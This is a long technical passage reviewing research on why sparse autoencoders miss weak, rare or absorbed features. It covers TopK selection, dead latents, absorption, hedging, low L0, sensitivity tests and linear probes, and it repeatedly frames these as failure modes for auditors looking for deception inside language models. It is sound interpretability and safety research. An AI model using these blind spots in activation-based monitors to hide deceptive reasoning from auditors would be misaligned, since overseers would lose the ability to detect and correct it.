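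Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested the low range more directly. They trained TopK dictionaries with $k = 32$ on SmolLM2, a small language model, and sorted each latent's activations by strength into ten equal groups. An evaluator saw four texts from one group and a fifth on which the latent was inactive, and had to pick the odd one out. Human evaluators were right 65% of the time across 56 latents, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time on the strongest groups. Accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest group than for the weakest, but it was still well above chance for the weakest. For the most interpretable latents, it stayed above 75% in the weak groups.

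In a second test, the latent was active on all five texts, but one text came from a different activation-strength group. When four texts came from the strongest group and one from the weakest, a language model picked out the weak one 51% of the time. So for at least some latents, a weak activation means something different from a strong one, and a label based on the strongest examples may not fit the weak ones. With one strong text among four weak ones, the model scored below chance, which suggests that the weak texts have less in common.

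The ten groups included only weak activations that TopK had kept, not the values it set to zero, so the study can't show whether scores just below the cutoff are meaningful. It does suggest that scores are unlikely to abruptly stop being meaningful there, since the cutoff depends on the other latents and not on what the score represents.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) concludes that the vast majority of latents "contribute negligibly", because in the median SAE 3.3% of the latents supply half of the total activation strength and 26.6% supply 90% of it. That doesn't follow if contributing means affecting the model, because a rare latent's total activation is small and doesn't reflect how heavily later layers weight its direction.

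There is also evidence that latents drop out when their feature should still be present. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel" in models of up to 27 billion parameters. Adding adjectives typically silenced 20% to 60% of the latents that had been active on the noun, although a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Among the lost latents that had been active at an earlier layer, about 80% of the scores on the noun were near zero, and few were strongly negative. For JumpReLU, "near zero" meant closer to zero than the latent's threshold.

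A score in that range could be a weakened signal or no signal at all, and the experiment doesn't distinguish them. Bolik and colleagues doubt that interference alone explains the losses. They also doubt that absorption does, because dictionaries designed to reduce it showed a similar pattern. In a TopK dictionary, some losses of this kind would be unavoidable, since every latent that enters the top $k$ pushes another out.

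### Faint signals and diffuse ones

So far the weak feature has been *faint*, with a small coefficient along a single direction. A signal can also be *diffuse*, meaning large in total but spread over many directions, with a small coefficient on each. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that sparse coding suppresses diffuse signals even when the dictionary is perfect.

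Their model describes the activation of a language model while it reasons step by step:

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

The direction $v_1$ stands for a stable cue, such as the word "wait", which often appears in written reasoning. The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies between equivalent ways of writing the reasoning. Its coefficient on each of $m$ other directions is normally distributed with mean zero and variance $1/m$. The expected squared length of $bg$ is $b^2$ for any $m$, but the typical size of its coefficient on each direction is only $b/\sqrt{m}$.

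Both rules easily retain the cue. L1 reduces its coefficient to $a - \lambda$, as it does for any single latent. TopK leaves the coefficient unchanged unless at least $k$ of the other coefficients are larger, which happens with probability at most $2m\, e^{-a^2 m / 2b^2}$.

The diffuse part does not. L1 compares each of its coefficients with $\lambda$ separately, and the more directions the signal is spread over, the fewer of them get past. With the penalty written as above, the expected squared length that survives is at most

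$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda \sqrt{m}}{b}$$

which falls exponentially as $m$ grows. For TopK, the proof uses the fact that $k$ survivors can't hold more than $k$ times the largest squared coefficient. That largest value grows only with the logarithm of $m$, so the share of $b^2$ that survives is at most

$$\frac{k}{m}\,\bigl(2 \ln(2m) + 2\bigr)$$

Let $a = b = 5$ and $m = 100$, so that the cue and the diffuse part are equally large in total and the typical diffuse coefficient is 0.5. L1 with $\lambda = 1.5$ reduces the cue from 5 to 3.5 and removes at least 99.7% of the diffuse part's squared length. TopK with $k = 4$ keeps the cue in full but only three of the 100 diffuse directions. By direct calculation, those three hold about 19% of the diffuse part's squared length, compared with the theorem's upper limit of 50%. They also change at random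 from one input to the next, so no single latent tracks the behaviour.

A faint signal and a diffuse one therefore need different remedies. Raising $k$ by one or slightly lowering the threshold can be enough to keep a faint feature, whereas keeping a fixed share of a diffuse signal requires $k$ to grow almost in proportion to $m$. Cutting a diffuse signal also leaves a larger residual. In these two examples, the squared length of TopK's residual is about 20 for the diffuse part and 1 for the faint feature.

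The theorems are less worrying for audits than they may first appear, because sparse coding preserves the cue, which alone reveals whether the model is reasoning. No linear readout could use $g$ for this, since $g$ averages zero along every fixed direction. Sparse coding does lose information about how one piece of reasoning differs from another. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs behave.

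Those experiments tested latents that were more active on reasoning than on other text, by inserting a few of the tokens that most activate each latent into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the latents responded. The effect was weaker in Gemma-2-9B, where at most 8% responded strongly and more than half hardly responded. For the latents that didn't respond, a language model searched for counterexamples, and none of the latents it examined tracked reasoning itself. These results fit the theorems but don't confirm their mechanism, because comparing two kinds of text tends to pick out cue words whatever the selection rule, and the Gemma-2 dictionaries use JumpReLU, which neither theorem covers.

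Whether a signal counts as diffuse also depends on the dictionary. If deception always raised the same hundred latents by 0.5 each, together they would form a single direction with a coefficient of 5. One latent could represent that direction, and it would easily rank in the top four in the worked example. If an auditor's dictionary had no such latent, the failure would be due to training rather than the selection rule.

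## When does training fail to learn a weak feature at all?

A selection rule can keep a feature only if some latent represents it. Latents start in random directions, so training has to turn one of them towards the feature. Under TopK, training on an input can change only the latents that win the competition to be active on it.

### Why a latent that never wins stops learning

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which is how much the loss would change if the weight moved slightly. Let $e_i$ be latent $i$'s row of the encoder, $d_i$ its decoder direction and $r = x - \hat{x}$ the residual. If TopK keeps latent $i$ on an input, the gradients of the squared error are

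$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i} = -2\,(d_i \cdot r)\,(x - b_{pre}), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial d_i} = -2\, z_i\, r$$

When TopK drops a latent on an input, the gradient for its weights is zero, because a slight change to them would not alter the reconstruction. A latent that TopK drops on every input therefore never changes, and it can recover only if something else changes, such as the scores of its competitors. A ReLU has the same effect on a latent whose score is always negative.

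When a latent dies, another can still learn the missing feature, because no latent is tied to a feature in advance. But each death leaves fewer latents available, and weak or rare features are likely to be the first left without one, because omitting them adds least to the average error.

A dictionary can also miss features when none of its latents are dead. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) compared two ways of scoring latents in BatchTopK dictionaries trained on Qwen3-8B. The usual score increases with both the activation's length and how closely its direction matches the latent's. BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a batch, so tokens with long activations can take places from other tokens, even though the model rescales activations before each block, which mostly removes the effect of their length. The new score depends mainly on direction. Both kinds of dictionary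 explained about 77% of the variance and had no dead latents, but on eight classification datasets the best single latent was right 81% of the time with the new score and 67% with the usual one.

Most of that gap came from features that the usual dictionary had never learned. The latents it learned instead were active 22 times as often on the longest quarter of activations as on the shortest. Reweighting the loss to equalise gradients between long and short activations barely helped, which suggests that selection was the main cause. The missing features weren't all obscure, since the largest gaps were in recognising languages and programming code. But the usual score did 3.5 points better on sentiment.

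### What the auxiliary loss can repair

The standard remedy for dead latents is an auxiliary loss called AuxK. Gao and colleagues typically count a latent as dead once it has been inactive for 10 million tokens. On each input they take the dead latents with the highest scores, usually 512 of them, and use these to reconstruct the residual. If $\hat{r}$ is that reconstruction, the full loss is

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert r - \hat{r} \rVert^2$$

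with $\alpha$ usually set to 1/32. The dead latents get a gradient again, and it pulls them towards whatever the rest of the dictionary has missed. Gao and colleagues also start each latent with its encoder row parallel to its decoder direction. With both measures, only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent dictionary were dead.

The residual contains traces of unlearned features, including weak ones. But AuxK also minimises a squared error, so it favours the largest patterns in the residual.

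The 10-million-token rule can also make very rare features harder to learn. Gao and colleagues trained their largest dictionary on 40 billion tokens, which would contain about 400 examples of a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens. A latent for that feature would usually be inactive long enough between examples to count as dead, and AuxK would start training it to represent something else. Gao and colleagues call one activation per 10 million tokens "in some sense the minimum density", but add that rarer latents may survive because AuxK has a small weight.

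AuxK doesn't always revive dead latents. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on synthetic data with known features, found that dead latents became more common when L0 was as low as 15, even with an auxiliary loss. These latents activated occasionally, but rarely enough to count as dead, and the paper suggests that training settled into a poor solution. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), revival took much longer with a small $k$, especially in wide dictionaries, and in some dictionaries some latents were never revived.

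A dictionary with few dead latents can still be inaccurate. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports tests on synthetic data in which one method left only two latents dead but recovered the true features less accurately than the paper's own method, which had about the same number of dead latents.

### Latents that are dead before training starts

The same SAE, trained in the same way, can end up with almost no dead latents on GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced this difference to the average activation. In some models, a few entries of the activation are large on every token and hardly vary. If $\mu$ is the average activation and the offset starts at zero, a latent's score before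 training is

$$s_i(x) = e_i \cdot \mu + e_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first term is a constant shift, and only the second depends on the input. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on the large entry has a shift of 10, so it is active on every input, while a latent with a weight of −0.01 has a shift of −10 and is never active.

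Simon and colleagues distinguish two kinds of death. In *death by ReLU*, no input raises the latent's score above zero. In *death by TopK*, the score may be positive on some inputs but is never among the $k$ largest. They predict how common each is from the outlier ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

where $\sigma$ is the vector of the entries' standard deviations.

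The prediction relies on the encoder rows being random directions of length one. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the shifts then follow a normal distribution across latents, with a standard deviation of $\lVert \mu \rVert / \sqrt{d}$. The part of a score that depends on the input has a standard deviation of $\lVert \sigma \rVert / \sqrt{d}$. Over 100,000 inputs, its largest value is about $C = 4.26$ standard deviations. A latent therefore dies by ReLU if its shift is below $-C \lVert \sigma \rVert / \sqrt{d}$. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts cancels $d$ and gives

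$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $u$.

Under TopK the latent has to do more than exceed zero. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts largely determine the ranking, so nearly the same $k$ latents win on every input. To get in, a latent has to reach the level that only $k$ of the $n$ shifts exceed, which is $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$ standard deviations above the average shift. The share that never does is

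$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

With $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42. If $\gamma = 5$, then $C/\gamma$ is 0.85 and $\Phi(2.42 - 0.85)$ is about 0.94, so about 94% of the latents are dead before training begins. These include the roughly 20% that, by the first formula, can never score above zero. As $\gamma$ grows, the share of dead latents approaches $1 - k/n$, or 99.2%.

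Simon and colleagues compared $\gamma$ with the actual death rates in 454 combinations of model and layer, drawn from language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation was 0.89 for TopK deaths and 0.82 for ReLU deaths. The ReLU formula predicts too many deaths where activations have unusually extreme values. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, the largest value was typically eight standard deviations instead of 4.26, which kept some latents from dying.

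### Which latents come back

Training revives latents dead by TopK much faster than latents dead by ReLU. On synthetic data with $\gamma = 20$, latents dead by TopK came back within about 200,000 steps. The latents that TopK selected early on first learned to reproduce the average activation, then their scores fell and TopK could select others. Latents dead by ReLU came back only as the SAE's learned offset moved towards $\mu$, and when Simon and colleagues froze the offset, none of them recovered. When $\gamma$ was 30 or more, 75% to 90% of all latents were still dead after two million steps.

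AuxK doesn't solve this, because it also applies a ReLU to the dead latents' scores, so those with negative scores still get no gradient. It helps indirectly by preventing, at moderate $\gamma$, most of the later deaths, which happen when the early winners' scores fall and pull some other latents' scores below zero.

Mean-centering avoids the wait by starting the offset at the centre of the activations, which removes the constant shift. At initialization, it cut the share of dead latents from 83% to almost none in ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3. But a few extreme tokens can distort the average. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT, centering on the average raised the share of dead latents from 55% to 89%, while centering on the geometric median, which extreme tokens affect much less, reduced it to zero.

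Preventing latents from dying also recovers features. A centered dictionary of 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts in ESM3, while an uncentered one of 8,192 captured only 73. The larger dictionary lost concepts because too few working latents remained. Its dead latents had been random directions, so their deaths didn't affect weak features in particular.

Some latents stay dead after centering, and these deaths are more directly related to weakness. In Evo1, a genomic model, four of the 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance. After centering, 73% of latents were still dead at initialization, and about 58% were dead after training. A latent's score varies a lot only if its direction overlaps with one of the few high-variance components, so those latents win on almost every input. A latent whose score rises and falls with a stronger one's, but by less, never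 overtakes it. The deaths disappeared when Simon and colleagues rescaled all components to equal variance, which is called whitening.

It is less clear how much of this applies to language models. Simon and colleagues could train an SAE with no dead latents for every language model in their suite. In the layer of GPT-2 where the most deaths remained despite centering, a third of the latents were dead at initialization without centering, and none were with it. Death at initialization therefore can't explain why a well-trained dictionary for such a model lacks a feature. But these models were small, with roughly 400 million parameters or fewer, and the standard dictionary had only 8,192 latents. Dictionaries for frontier models can be thousands of times wider.

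### What an optimal dictionary can leave out

Even perfect training might leave a weak feature unlearned if learning it would not lower the loss. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) analyzes when this can happen for dictionaries with an L1 penalty. It uses the same L1 loss as the previous section, but assumes each input gets the best possible code instead of the one a trained encoder would produce.

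The first result concerns adding a latent. Suppose an input has a residual $r$, and a new latent points along it with a small coefficient $c$. The squared error on that input falls from $\lVert r \rVert^2$ to $(\lVert r \rVert - c)^2$, and the penalty rises by $2\lambda c$. The net saving is

$$2c\,(\lVert r \rVert - \lambda) - c^2$$

which can be positive only if the residual is longer than $\lambda$. Dorrell proves that latents dedicated to a single input are the only ones that need checking. If a dictionary is already locally optimal and no input's residual exceeds $\lambda$ in length, then no extra latent lowers the loss, however many inputs it serves.

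A feature whose coefficient is below $\lambda$ can therefore stay in the residual forever, provided that nothing else in the residual raises the residual's length above $\lambda$. This is true however common the feature is and however much it affects the model's behaviour.

The second result concerns existing latents, one of which could also represent the missing feature if the two directions overlap. This may not lower the loss if the missing feature varies widely on inputs where the latent is off. The latent would then have to become active on many more inputs, and the extra penalty can exceed the improvement in reconstruction. In that case, the feature can stay unlearned.

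For a rare on/off feature with coefficient $c$ that is sometimes present while the latent is off, Dorrell's condition reduces to approximately

$$\cos\theta \le \frac{\lambda}{c}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a feature with a coefficient of 5 can stay in the residual only if its cosine with every such latent is at most 0.1. For a feature with a coefficient of 1, the limit is 0.5, so weak features are much easier to leave out. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, which means that it shows which features an optimal dictionary may omit, not which ones it will. It also works differently when the missing feature occurs only alongside a more general one, because the general feature's latent then tends to absorb it.

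These results are for L1 dictionaries and don't carry over directly to TopK, which has no $\lambda$. With ideal codes, a TopK dictionary could always reduce the error on a badly reconstructed input by adding a latent in that input's direction, so there is no residual length below which features stop being worth learning. Its limits are the number of latents and the training process.

An optimal dictionary is optimal only for the data it was trained on. Dorrell took dictionaries trained on GPT-2's activations for web text and applied them to other datasets. The clearest violations of the residual conditions were in programming code, where the residual contained structure that the dictionary could usefully have learned. Transcripts of a model deceiving someone could differ as much from the text used to train an auditor's dictionary, though Dorrell didn't test any.

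### Do wider dictionaries find the missing features?

Wider dictionaries find more features, but with diminishing returns. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained L1 dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The shares of dead latents were 2%, 35% and 65%, respectively, so the largest dictionary was 32 times as wide as the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents. Templeton and colleagues also report that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary has to be to represent it. The model could list every London borough, but in the largest dictionary they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

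Concept frequency also seems to matter in much smaller dictionaries. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) looked for latents matching labelled attributes in bird photographs. Very few of the birds have purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved with the best-matching latent for that attribute showed it. The paper attributes this to too few training examples. On the activations of one vision model, wider TopK dictionaries matched the labels better up to 2,048 latents, while BatchTopK dictionaries peaked at 512 and then got worse.

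One reason for the diminishing returns is that each latent in a wider dictionary gets less training. If $k$ is fixed, the average number of times a latent is selected is proportional to the number of training tokens divided by the number of latents. Gao and colleagues found that, on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew only as the 0.65th power of the number of latents. If training stops at convergence, each latent in a dictionary 16 times as wide is selected, on average, 38% as many times. Naihin and Stambler saw a related effect at equal L0, where tripling the width of the usual dictionary raised the share of dead latents from 77.4% to 89.4%.

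New latents may also go to combinations of strong features instead of weak ones. Suppose an input contains two features at right angles, with coefficients of 3 and 4. Reproducing it exactly takes a summed strength of 7 with two separate latents, but only 5 with a single latent pointing at the combination. With $\lambda = 0.5$, adding the combined latent lowers the L1 loss on that input by 1.75. A latent for a weak feature with a coefficient of 1 would lower the loss by only 0.25 each time the feature occurred, so the feature would have to occur seven times as often as the combination to give the same total reduction. Dorrell shows that, in the limit of a very wide dictionary, each input can have its own latent. Such a dictionary reconstructs the activations well but no longer separates them into features.

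Width therefore helps most with features that are strong but rare. A weak, common feature can have enough training examples and still be left out of most of the codes it belongs in. In the invented model from the first section, the weak feature occurs on half of all tokens, and if $k$ were 5, its latent would be selected on only about 3% of those. That is still 1.5% of all tokens, more than any ordinary feature occurs on, so training would have plenty of examples. Selection would leave out the feature on the other 97% of the tokens where it occurs, and a larger $k$ would reduce that share but extra latents would not.

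A feature that is both weak and rare has both problems. If the same weak feature occurred on one token in 100,000, its latent would be selected on about one token in 3.5 million at $k = 5$, even if the latent already pointed in exactly the right direction. Signs of deception could well be both weak and rare in ordinary training text.

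## Can a weak feature be absorbed into stronger ones?

A weak feature can also appear in the reconstruction through another feature's latent. This can happen when one feature always accompanies another, the dictionary is too narrow, or too few latents are allowed to be active at once.

### A spelling latent that skips "short"

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) prompted the language model Gemma-2-2B to name the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a linear classifier fitted to labelled activations. They then searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU dictionaries, for latents that matched the probes.

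In one dictionary, the latent closest to the "S" probe detects words beginning with S fairly well, with an F1 of 0.81. But it is inactive on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. A latent for the word "short" is active instead. Its cosine with the probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it is about five times as strong, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S".

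The model uses that contribution. Zeroing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, zeroing that latent no longer had a significant effect.

They found absorption of this kind in every language-model dictionary they tested, including L1 and TopK ones. It was more common in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. They probably undercount it because they include only cases where the main latent is completely off and one other latent has by far the largest effect.

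Absorption is a troublesome form of *feature splitting*, in which a wider dictionary replaces one general latent with several specific ones. Splitting can be harmless, as in one Gemma Scope dictionary that has separate latents for words starting with "l" and with "L", which an auditor could easily find and combine. With absorption, the general latent seems to cover the whole concept, but its exceptions are scattered among latents with unrelated labels.

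### Why absorption lowers the loss

Let $w_1$ be the direction of "starts with S" and $w_2$ the direction of "short", at right angles and each with a coefficient of 1 when present. The first is the parent feature and the second the child, because "short" never occurs without "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues consider dictionaries with encoder rows $e_i$ and decoder directions $d_i$ that depend on a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

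$$e_1 = w_1 - \delta w_2, \quad d_1 = w_1, \qquad e_2 = w_2, \quad d_2 = w_2 + \delta w_1$$

On "short" the activation is $w_1 + w_2$, so the two latents score $1 - \delta$ and 1. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,w_1 + (w_2 + \delta w_1) = w_1 + w_2$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. The summed strength is $2 - \delta$, so the L1 penalty is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the general latent is off. Nothing changes on other words beginning with S. The proof lets $d_2$ become longer than one, but directions of length one still give a saving, as with the combined latents of the previous section.

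With a parent coefficient of $a$ and a child coefficient of $c$, absorption reduces the summed strength from $a + c$ to $\sqrt{a^2 + c^2}$. If $a = 1$ and $c = 5$, the sum falls from 6 to 5.10, a reduction of 90% of what the weak parent would add with its own latent. If both are 5, the reduction is 59% of what the parent would add, but it is larger in absolute terms, so strong features are also at risk of absorption.

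TopK doesn't penalize activation strength, but absorption frees a place for another latent. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK dictionary on 12 synthetic features with $k = 2$ and saw the same pattern. Absorption has a further benefit when the parent is too weak for its own latent to be selected, because tilting the child latent's direction towards the parent can still include the parent in the reconstruction.

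Absorption can also be partial. In a synthetic test where the parent's strength varied, the parent's latent stayed on as a small correction. Its value was 1.00 when the parent occurred alone and 0.22 when both features were at full strength, and it reached zero when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. A value as small as 0.22 would be among the first that TopK or a JumpReLU threshold removes. So absorption can weaken an ordinary feature's latent enough for selection to drop it.

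### Why a parent and its child can't both be stable

Dorrell proves a more general result for L1 dictionaries with ideal codes, using "dog" and "labrador" as an example. If a dictionary has a latent for each, a small change always lowers the loss. Whenever the labrador latent has value $z$, lower the dog latent by $\varepsilon z$, and tilt the labrador direction towards the dog direction by $\varepsilon$ to make up for it. The reconstruction stays the same. Because directions must have length one, the labrador latent has to rise by about $\varepsilon z \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. The summed strength therefore changes by

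$$-\varepsilon z\,(1 - \cos\theta)$$

which is a saving unless the two directions are identical.

The change is possible only because every labrador is a dog, so the dog latent is always above zero when the labrador latent is active. If the two features were independent, the labrador feature would sometimes occur without the dog feature, and the dog latent would then have to go below zero.

Dorrell identifies two stable alternatives. The dictionary can split "dog" into one latent per breed, or keep a "dog" latent that is active only for dogs without a latent of their own. Either way, the latents no longer overlap. Dorrell checked 14 million pairs of latents in a GPT-2 dictionary and found none that broke the stability condition on the kind of text used for training. Some pairs did break it on French Wikipedia and on programming code, so whether two latents form a hierarchy depends on the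 text.

Suppose a model represents deception with a coefficient of 2 and sales pitches with a coefficient of 6, at right angles, and every sales pitch in the dictionary's training text is deceptive. Separate latents need a summed strength of 8, but a single "sales pitch" latent that also contains the deceptive component needs only 6.32. The general deception latent would then activate on lies about homework or money but not in any sales dialogue. An auditor who checked it in a sales dialogue would see zero and find nothing missing in the residual.

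This depends on nearly all the sales pitches being deceptive. On an honest one, the merged latent would have a value of about 5.7 and wrongly add 1.8 of deception to the reconstruction. Training would penalise that error. In one of the spelling study's synthetic tests, the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, and absorption was only partial, with the parent's latent at 0.67 when both were present.

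### Mixing in a dictionary that is too narrow

Absorption requires a latent for each feature. If the dictionary has too few latents, one latent can represent parts of several features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied this with two features and a single latent. When the features were independent, the latent represented only the more common one. When the less common feature occurred only alongside the more common one, the latent also contained some of the less common feature.

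Minimizing squared error causes this absorption. In one of their examples, the parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with its child on 10%, both with a coefficient of 1. A latent for the parent alone misses the child on 10% of inputs, so the average error is 0.10. Without an offset, the best single latent contains about 0.3 of the child for each unit of the parent, which lowers the error to 0.07. This latent overstates the child when the child is absent, but the error this adds is smaller than the error it removes when the child is present. If the child were only a fifth as strong, the best latent would contain just 0.05 of it. The traces that a weak feature without its own latent leaves in stronger latents may therefore be too faint to notice.

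Chanin and colleagues call this *hedging*. Hedging doesn't require a strict hierarchy between features. If two features merely tend to occur together, a strong enough L1 penalty can prevent hedging, because the mixed latent would be active more often. If they tend not to occur together, the latent includes a negative component of the missing feature, and a stronger penalty doesn't prevent hedging.

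One experiment measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continuing training. If the old latents had contained parts of the features the new latents learned, their directions should shift as the new latents took over those parts. The shift was larger than for random directions at every dictionary width from 128 to 65,536, and much larger in narrow dictionaries. For example, a new latent for CSS stylesheets drew most heavily on an old latent for "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link to them.

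A wider dictionary therefore has less hedging but more absorption. Remedies that train narrow dictionaries inside a wide one tend to reduce absorption but increase hedging.

### Mixing when L0 is too low

A dictionary can have enough latents and still mix features if too few may be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) created synthetic activations from 50 features that had orthogonal directions but tended to occur together or apart, with 11 present on average. A BatchTopK dictionary with 50 latents learned every feature exactly when its L0, the average number of latents active per input, was also 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, while at an L0 of 18, some were mixtures but many were still correct.

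In a smaller test with five features, two of them present on average, they started training from the correct dictionary and set L0 to 1.8. Training moved the dictionary away from the correct one. Each latent picked up a positive component of features that tended to occur with its own feature and a negative component of those that tended not to. Uncorrelated features did not mix.

The mixtures reconstruct the activations better. In the larger test, the correct dictionary had a squared error of 4.88 when limited to five active latents, while the trained dictionary had 2.73. Researchers often compare dictionaries by their reconstruction error at equal L0, and here they would reject the correct one on that basis.

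An example from the paper's proof shows why. Suppose only one latent may be active, the first of two features occurs alone on 40% of inputs, and both occur together on another 40%. All coefficients are 1. A correct dictionary misses one feature whenever both are present, so its average error is 0.4. A dictionary with one latent for the first feature and one for the pair has no error. This is absorption again, because the first latent is inactive whenever the second feature is present.

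For real models nobody knows the correct L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a proxy. Mixed latents share components, which makes their directions overlap more. The proxy is the average overlap between all pairs of the $n$ decoder directions:

$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert$$

In the synthetic test, the overlap was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In BatchTopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that could use only a few latents worked best near that point in both models. In one Gemma layer, the overlap hardly changed over a wide range of L0 above that point, so it is more useful for ruling out low values than for finding the best one.

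Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most dictionaries in use have too low an L0, because a "cursory search" of Neuronpedia, a website that hosts dictionaries, found many below 100, even for large models. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Their experiments cover a few layers of two small models, and their synthetic tests show that the best L0 is lower for narrower dictionaries. The spelling study also points to lower values, since single latents tracked first letters best at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second. The best value also varied by letter, so a single L0 probably doesn't suit every feature. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that it was too high for some latents and too low for others.

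### Which effects need competition by size

Only the loss of selection described earlier depends on comparing latents by size.

| Effect | Cause | Worse when | Found with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost selection | Score too low to be kept | $k$ is low or thresholds are high | TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU |
| Absorption | Any pressure for sparsity, plus a hierarchy | Dictionary is wide, L0 is low | L1, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU |
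| Hedging | Squared error with too few latents | Dictionary is narrow | L1, BatchTopK |
| Mixing at low L0 | Squared error with too few active latents | L0 is below the number of features present | BatchTopK, JumpReLU |

Replacing TopK with a rule that ignores the other latents' scores would therefore not prevent absorption or mixing. Raising L0 should reduce absorption and the mixing caused by a low L0, but it can't add latents to a dictionary that has too few.

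A feature's strength still affects how well it is represented. In the larger synthetic test, the features had similar average strengths, so none consistently ranked last. In a language model with a low L0, weak features would usually be dropped first, and could then be reconstructed only through stronger latents that tend to be active at the same time.

### How often latents miss

An auditor needs to know how often a latent is inactive on text that fits its label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) estimated this without using labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 texts on which a latent was active and had it write ten new ones of the same kind. The latent's *sensitivity* is the share of the new texts on which it is active.

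In a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents, 1,347 of those tested had high interpretability scores. Most of these were active on more than half of the new texts, but 82 (6%) were active on at most half, including 23 (1.7%) that were active on at most a fifth. The new texts apparently didn't cause these failures, since human judges rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of actual activating texts.

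Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. It was also higher at higher L0. Absorption is likewise worse in larger dictionaries and at lower L0, which suggests that it causes some of the misses, but Tian and colleagues did not identify the cause of each one. A latent whose score fell just below its JumpReLU threshold would also count as a miss in this test.

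These averages may be too optimistic for safety-relevant features. Tian and colleagues excluded latents with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens and those that often became inactive when an example was cut to about 20 tokens. Together these filters removed 79% of the latents in the million-latent dictionaries, and a latent for deception could fail both.

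## Do dictionaries lose information that a linear probe can read?

Sensitivity tests only detect when an existing latent misses examples of its feature. A linear probe can also detect features that have no latent, because it starts from labelled examples of a concept rather than the dictionary. If a probe can find the concept in the model's activations but not in the dictionary's version of them, the dictionary may have lost it.

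### Four places to train a probe

A linear probe gives an activation the score $w \cdot x + b$. Researchers can train one on the raw activation $x$, the latents, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ or the residual $r$. The raw probe's score splits exactly between the last two:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot r$$

In the earlier example with coefficients of 9, 7, 5, 4 and 1, a probe along the weakest feature's direction returns 1 on the activation. TopK with $k = 4$ drops that feature, so the probe returns 0 on the reconstruction and 1 on the residual.

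| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The raw probe fails | The model doesn't represent the concept linearly at this layer |
| The raw and residual probes work, the reconstruction probe fails | The feature lost selection or never got a latent |
| The reconstruction probe works, but no single latent does | The feature is absorbed, mixed or split, or the concept combines several features |
| One latent works | The dictionary has a matching latent, though its label may be wrong |

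A probe that detects a feature in the residual is, on its own, weak evidence that the dictionary lost the feature. For example, an L1 dictionary with $\lambda = 0.5$ reconstructs a coefficient of 5 as 4.5 and leaves 0.5 in the residual. A probe could detect the feature from that 0.5, even though the reconstruction still contains 90% of it.

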